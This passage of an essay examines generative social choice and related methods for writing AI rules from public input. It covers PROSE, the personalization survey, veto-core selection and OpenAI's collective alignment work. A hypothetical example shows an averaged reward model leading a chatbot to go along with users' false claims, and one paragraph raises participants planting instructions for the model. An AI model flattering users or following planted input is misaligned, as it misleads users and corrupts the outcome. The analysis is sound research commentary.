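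The violation rates are harder to trust than the means. The 100 test statements for each dataset came from drafts that PROSE generated while building its slate, so PROSE could already have added any of them, while the competing methods had no access to them. The test also can't reveal views that none of the drafts expressed. Even on its own drafts, PROSE had some violations on every dataset, whereas the exact property allows none.

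The evaluation put PROSE at a disadvantage in one respect. It used the judge's scores to find the best possible assignment of people to statements for the two single-prompt slates, but it scored PROSE on PROSE's original assignment. Reassigning people in the same way would typically have raised PROSE's average score by about 15%.

PROSE's slates are not pleasant to read. The balanced birth control slate has 14 statements, including "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down", a second version that ends in "subside", and the single word "Disappointing." This happens because a short statement can attract a few enthusiastic supporters early. By the time the algorithm lowers its threshold enough to accept a longer statement for the whole group, some of that group already have another statement. Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes and 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens to produce.

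### Choosing among comments that people wrote

These experiments test a model's writing and a selection rule together. Salim Hafid, Manon Berriche and Jean-Philippe Cointet tested selection rules alone in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, using comments that Americans had written on Remesh, a platform similar to Polis, about protests. They counted someone as unrepresented if that person approved none of the selected comments.

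On the two most divisive questions, rules based on JR and BJR left far fewer people unrepresented than the other rules when the slate was very short. The paper's own variant, DiverseBJR, usually did best with two or three comments. Picking the most approved comments did about as well as picking at random, or worse. A rule that favours comments with support across political groups did better than that but worse than the JR and BJR rules, and it requires knowing everyone's politics. With longer slates the advantage of JR and BJR shrank, and a rule that spreads its choices across the range of opinion sometimes beat both.

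This is some of the better evidence that the theory helps in practice, since no language model judged the results. But participants had voted on only a few comments each, so Remesh's software filled in the missing votes. The results held up on a British dataset with complete votes, though each group there had only five people and five comments, so there was little need for a selection rule.

### Average errors and minority views

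The measured error of 0.93 cannot serve as β in the theorem for imperfect queries, because it is an average and β is the worst error. An average of 0.93 over 500 predictions could mean that every prediction was off by 0.93, or that 345 were perfect and 155 were off by three levels. In the second case β is 3, and the guarantee allows a loss of at least 2β, or six levels, which is the entire scale. A single error of three levels is enough to make the guarantee empty. The worst case also includes statements that the process might write in future, so no finite test can establish it.

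An average also doesn't show whose opinions the model predicts badly. If GPT-4o is accurate for most people but inaccurate for those with unusual opinions, the average will look good even though the people who most need a guarantee of representation lose it.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gives evidence of a related problem in ordinary summaries. Zhu, Yang, Bakker and colleagues had 18 language models summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives, then scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. The opinions of people who believed most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that an algorithm picked out for their unusual content scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, although these came mostly from different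 people. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

These gaps are small, and a short summary of 1,000 opinions should give more room to common views than to rare ones. A gap alone therefore doesn't prove unfairness. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes biases that would be harder to defend. Language models give unequal weight to different parts of a long text, so a summary may omit a speaker because of when they spoke. The paper also cites an earlier study in which smaller models favoured left-of-centre opinions when summarising social media posts.

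Zhu and colleagues also found that general-purpose models are weak judges of summaries. The models' scores never correlated above 0.4 with human raters' scores, while a small model trained for the task reached about 0.48. The task differs from PROSE's evaluation, but the result is a reason to have people rate PROSE's slates too.

Generative social choice has some protection against losing minority views, because it writes statements for small groups of similar people instead of summarising everyone at once. Whether this is enough depends on how well the model predicts what people with rare views think. Fish and colleagues say that researchers must study and counteract bias against groups and viewpoints before anyone uses the process for high-stakes decisions. A good start would be to report prediction errors separately for people with rare views, and to let them rate the finished slate.

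## The chatbot personalization survey and the values of AI systems

Before the abortion survey, Fish and colleagues used their 2023 grant from OpenAI to try the process on OpenAI's question about adapting chatbots to their users. This survey is more relevant to AI developers than the abortion survey, but its evidence is weaker because it had no rival slate for comparison.

A generation sample of 100 US residents described their views at length and rated six example rules. Process 1 turned their answers into a slate of five rules, each with a short justification and an example. A validation sample of 100 other residents, who matched the population by sex, age and race, then rated how well each rule captured their full opinion, from "not at all" (0) to "perfectly" (4). The researchers assigned 20 people to each rule, as they later did in the abortion survey. Of the 100 people, 75 said their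 assigned rule captured their view "perfectly", 18 said "mostly", and seven said "somewhat" or less.

### Four rules on privacy and control

Four of the five rules concern privacy, data security and the user's control over personalization, and the other concerns truthfulness. This looks lopsided, especially since GPT-4 had returned near-copies of its own statements in the earlier experiments.

Fish and colleagues defend the split by counting how many people in the generation sample raised each theme. Privacy, data security or user control was mentioned by 72 people, close to the 80 that four rules are meant to represent, and others may have agreed without mentioning it. But 48 people raised truthfulness, which only one rule covers. Since the sample had 100 people, at least 20 raised both themes, and either kind of rule might suit them. A slate with three rules on privacy and control and two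 on truthfulness would fit these numbers about as well.

The ratings support the actual split. Nobody in the validation sample rated another rule higher than the one assigned to them, and only 20 people could be assigned to the truthfulness rule, so at most 20 people rated truthfulness above all four other rules.

The ratings also make a violation of BJR unlikely in the validation sample. A neglected group needs 20 people who would all rate some other rule higher than their own. The 75 people who already gave the top rating can't be among them, so the group would have to include 20 of the remaining 25. At least 13 of those 20 would already be "mostly" represented, so the common threshold would have to be "perfectly", and all 20 would have to give the new rule the top rating. Fish and colleagues can't rule this out, but the argument covers every possible rule, which makes it stronger than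 a comparison with a few alternatives.

### What 75 out of 100 means

The figure of 75 people is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers matched people to rules after seeing their ratings. Nobody preferred a rule they weren't assigned, so the 75 are the people who rated at least one of the five rules "perfectly". If five unrelated rules each got the top rating from a quarter of the population, about 76% of people (1 − 0.75⁵) would give the top rating to at least one. The real rules overlap, so each was probably more popular than that, but the example shows how much having five rules raises the total.

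One of the example rules gives a rough idea of what an organiser could achieve without the process. It required chatbots always to let users opt out of personalization, and it was not based on any participant's answers. In the generation sample, 49 people said this rule alone captured their opinion "perfectly", and only three rated it "poorly" or "not at all". A slate of five sensible rules written the same way might have come close to 75.

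Fish and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples directly. Before rating the opt-out rule, participants in the generation sample had worked through specific scenarios and written out their opinions, while those in the validation sample had read only an introduction. This could have made the generation sample pickier or made an opt-out seem more important to them. Having the same people rate a rival slate would have resolved this uncertainty, and the later abortion survey included one.

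The ratings may also measure agreement rather than utility in the theory's sense, which concerns a person's whole view. One rule about opt-outs is unlikely to have completely captured the views of 49 people who had just described them at length. Many of them probably meant that they agreed with it. If so, the survey shows that people agreed with the rules, and it is easier to write a rule people agree with than one that represents their views.

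### What a slate gives a developer

Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare answers, fitting a "reward model" that predicts which answers people prefer, and training the chatbot to score well on it. If one reward model is used to represent everybody, it averages over their disagreements.

Suppose a user asks for help with an argument that rests on a false claim. Of 100 people, 60 give a 5 to an answer that goes along with the user and a 2 to an answer that corrects the user. The other 40 give them a 1 and a 5. The averages are 3.4 and 3.2, so a chatbot trained to maximise the average would go along with the user every time, and 40 people would always get the answer they rate 1. The average also doesn't show this disagreement, since it could be 3.4 if all 100 people found the answer mediocre.

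A proportional slate of five would probably give the larger group three statements and the smaller group two. The developer would learn roughly how many people hold each view. Because the statements are text, the developer would also learn why people hold that view and what exceptions they would make. Someone who wants corrections only on medical questions can say so, whereas choosing between two answers doesn't show the reason for the choice.

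But the developer still has to choose what the chatbot does. The personalization slate makes this choice look easier than it usually is, because a company could protect privacy, give users control and insist on truthfulness all at once. Control and truthfulness conflict, however, when a user asks the chatbot to stop contradicting them. A proportional slate doesn't determine which should take priority, and counting the rules on each side would turn a description of opinion into a crude majority vote. Two papers from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

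### Choosing one statement that minorities can block

One option is to look for a single statement that the whole group can accept. The best-known tool for this is the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. As *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a fine-tuned language model drafts 16 group statements from the members' opinions, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze voting rule picks a winner. After four such rounds, the members themselves rank the four winners, and the Schulze rule picks the final statement.

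Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method is a majority rule, so a bare majority can decide the outcome however strongly the minority disagrees. Tessler and colleagues did find that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but that doesn't guarantee any particular minority an influence.

The alternative that Chooi and colleagues propose is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition T of the n voters blocks a statement a if there is a set of statements S such that

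- everyone in T prefers every statement in S to a, and
- S makes up more than 1 − |T|/n of all the statements.

The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. If 30% of people agree that more than 70% of the possible rules are better than a certain rule, they can block that rule, even if the other 70% of people love it.

When the number of possible statements is infinite, "70% of the statements" needs a definition. Chooi and colleagues define a set's share as the probability that a chosen source, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, produces a statement in the set. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. If a slight majority likes the insult best, the Schulze method selects it. Under the proportional veto core, any group of more than 1% of voters that prefers the neutral summaries can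 block the insult.

This makes the choice of source very important. If a developer's model rarely drafts rules that limit the company's use of data, people who want such limits would have less power to block the alternatives. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a neutral model, or drawing voters at random and writing a statement from each one's point of view.

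To find a suitable statement, the algorithm draws a batch of statements, picks a random voter, removes the remaining statement that this voter likes least, and repeats with new random voters until one statement is left. Under the guarantee, a coalition can block only if S exceeds the limit by some slack, ε. The batch size grows roughly with 1/ε² and does not depend on the population. Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For a slack of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 10,800 statements, far too many for a person to read, so a model would have to predict the votes.

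Much smaller batches worked in their simulations. They used a language model to simulate 100 voters with varied backgrounds and to write 100 statements on each of six political topics, then gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, a veto rule chose statements that needed an average slack of 0.0008, compared with 0.0108 for Schulze. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, needed 0.0865 and did worse than picking at random. The veto rule did best on every topic, but Schulze's failures were small too, at about one percentage point. The case for changing the Habermas machine therefore rests mainly on the guarantee, because the simulations don't suggest that Schulze usually treats minorities badly.

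A common-ground statement gives a developer something to act on, which a slate may not, but it leaves out who believes what. Smaller groups also get less protection, so the small minority that opposed restrictions in the Collective Dialogues sessions could block only the few rules it found worst.

### Answering with a range of views

The other response is to represent several views. In simulation-augmented generation, which Milli and colleagues proposed in 2026, a chatbot consults simulated people before it answers a contentious question. Kraiczy and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether national military service should be mandatory. The system identifies a relevant population, perhaps the user's country, and selects about ten simulated people from a pool of perhaps a thousand. One might raise the need for defence, and another the years that conscripts lose. The chatbot then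 combines their views into one answer that reflects the range of opinion.

The selection has to be proportional. Otherwise, all ten answers might come from the largest group. Kraiczy and colleagues use a criterion related to JR. If ten answers are chosen, a group with a fifth of the pool has a claim to two. The group can object if everyone in it values some unchosen answer at a certain level or higher, while fewer than two of the chosen answers reach that level for any member of the group.

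When every simulated person has already answered, the algorithm meets this condition by giving each person an equal budget and gradually lowering the rating at which an answer counts as approved. Once an answer's supporters have a tenth of the total budget between them, the algorithm selects it and deducts that amount from their budgets, which leaves them with less influence over the remaining places. A faster version predicts which people to consult, so the system can select ten answers without generating a thousand.

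In tests on political questions and personal advice, the faster version met the condition more often than random selection or ordinary clustering. These tests measured only how well the simulated people were represented, so fair selection won't help a group that the simulations misrepresent. Kraiczy and colleagues also leave the final step, in which the chatbot merges the ten answers, for later work, and a model could still drop a minority's view during that step.

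This approach suits questions on which a chatbot can reasonably present several opinions. It doesn't help much with a rule such as whether to remember users' conversations by default, because the company has to pick one default for everyone who hasn't changed the setting.

### Would the losing side accept the result?

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask whether language models can serve the purposes for which people value democracy. They list six: equal standing, control over those in power, participation in public life, peaceful compromise between rival interests, changing one's mind through contact with others, and better decisions through pooled knowledge.

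Lazar and Manuali's most serious objection is that losers have little reason to accept a compromise when a language model writes the winning statement and predicts its support, particularly if they suspect bias or tampering. After an ordinary vote, the losers can check the count and see why they lost. They can't inspect how a language model produced its statement and prediction, and a second run might give a different result. Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics is short of proposals, and they suspect that some generated statements win approval by being vague enough to hide disagreement.

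Another objection is that the process treats opinions as fixed. People fill in a survey alone, and a model then predicts what they would think of other statements. They never meet anyone who disagrees, so they have no chance to change their minds or to understand why the other side won't change theirs. Letting people revise their answers would help them change their minds, but it wouldn't help them much in understanding the other side.

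Some of this criticism applies less to generative social choice than Lazar and Manuali suggest. The rule that selects the slate is explicit, and anyone with the predicted ratings could check the result. They also say that the 16% of people in the abortion survey who did not feel "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented saw a significant divergence between the statements and the opinions behind them. But those people had supplied none of the opinions, and 15 of the 16 still rated their statement "well" or better. The objection to the drafts and predicted ratings still holds, because nobody can check those by hand.

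Fish and colleagues answer the worry about opacity with "trust, but verify", the final vote in which participants can propose alternatives and overturn the slate. This is a good answer because a group that complains of neglect could point to a statement and show that it has at least n/k supporters. If the group can't, it has a reason to accept the slate that doesn't depend on trusting the model.

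But if 100 participants each propose a statement for the vote, everyone has 105 to rate, and large consultations again have more statements than anyone can vote on. A vote at the end also doesn't give people a reason to talk to each other. Neither pilot survey included such a vote, so nobody knows how often a slate would fail.

Lazar and Manuali see little harm in using these tools to help design chatbots, where the stakes are lower than when state power is used. They would keep language models out of formal decisions but welcome online forums where citizens can discover what others believe. A slate published as a description of public opinion would serve that purpose well, but their objections become much stronger if a company presents the slate as the public's decision.

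### Bias and manipulated input

A biased model could distort a slate without anyone intending it. Fish and colleagues predicted ratings in the chatbot survey with a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training on human feedback. They chose it mainly for technical reasons, but also cited evidence that such training shifts models towards the opinions of certain groups.

Chooi and colleagues found signs of a similar tilt when they restricted their simulation to conservative voters. On abortion, the statements GPT wrote to find common ground, without information about the voters, needed an average slack of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random statement. Giving GPT descriptions of the voters reduced this to 0.11, while the veto rule needed only 0.001. The voters were simulated, so this is weak evidence about real conservatives, but it suggests that detailed information about participants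 reduces the problem without removing it. Human summarisers are biased too, but Lazar and Manuali point out that the errors of many different people tend to cancel out, whereas one widely used model repeats the same error everywhere.

Participants can also try to manipulate the process. Someone might submit instructions to the model instead of an opinion, hoping to influence what it writes for everyone. An ordinary ballot limits a dishonest voter to one vote, but this kind of manipulation could affect a whole statement if it succeeded. Fish and colleagues say the process needs protection against such input before anyone uses it for high-stakes decisions. The final vote would provide some protection, since a planted statement would still need real supporters.

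### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI has continued to ask the public about its models' behaviour, but with a different method. It now asks mainly about the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

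OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. The automated version resembles generative social choice in that a model drafts text and then predicts its effect. But it did not require proportional representation, and a change can raise overall agreement while making things worse for a minority. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that the participants shared and left for future research the disagreements among them, which a proportional slate is designed to show.

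The company adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, which it lists as a limitation, and acknowledges that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate enough. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company is still investing in this kind of public input, and a broad group of its staff approves the final changes. The public's role is therefore still advisory, as in the 2023 programme.

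It is not clear that any developer has used generative social choice to set a model's rules. Procaccia and researchers at Meta wrote the paper on simulated people, but it tests a way of selecting simulations and does not describe a product in use.
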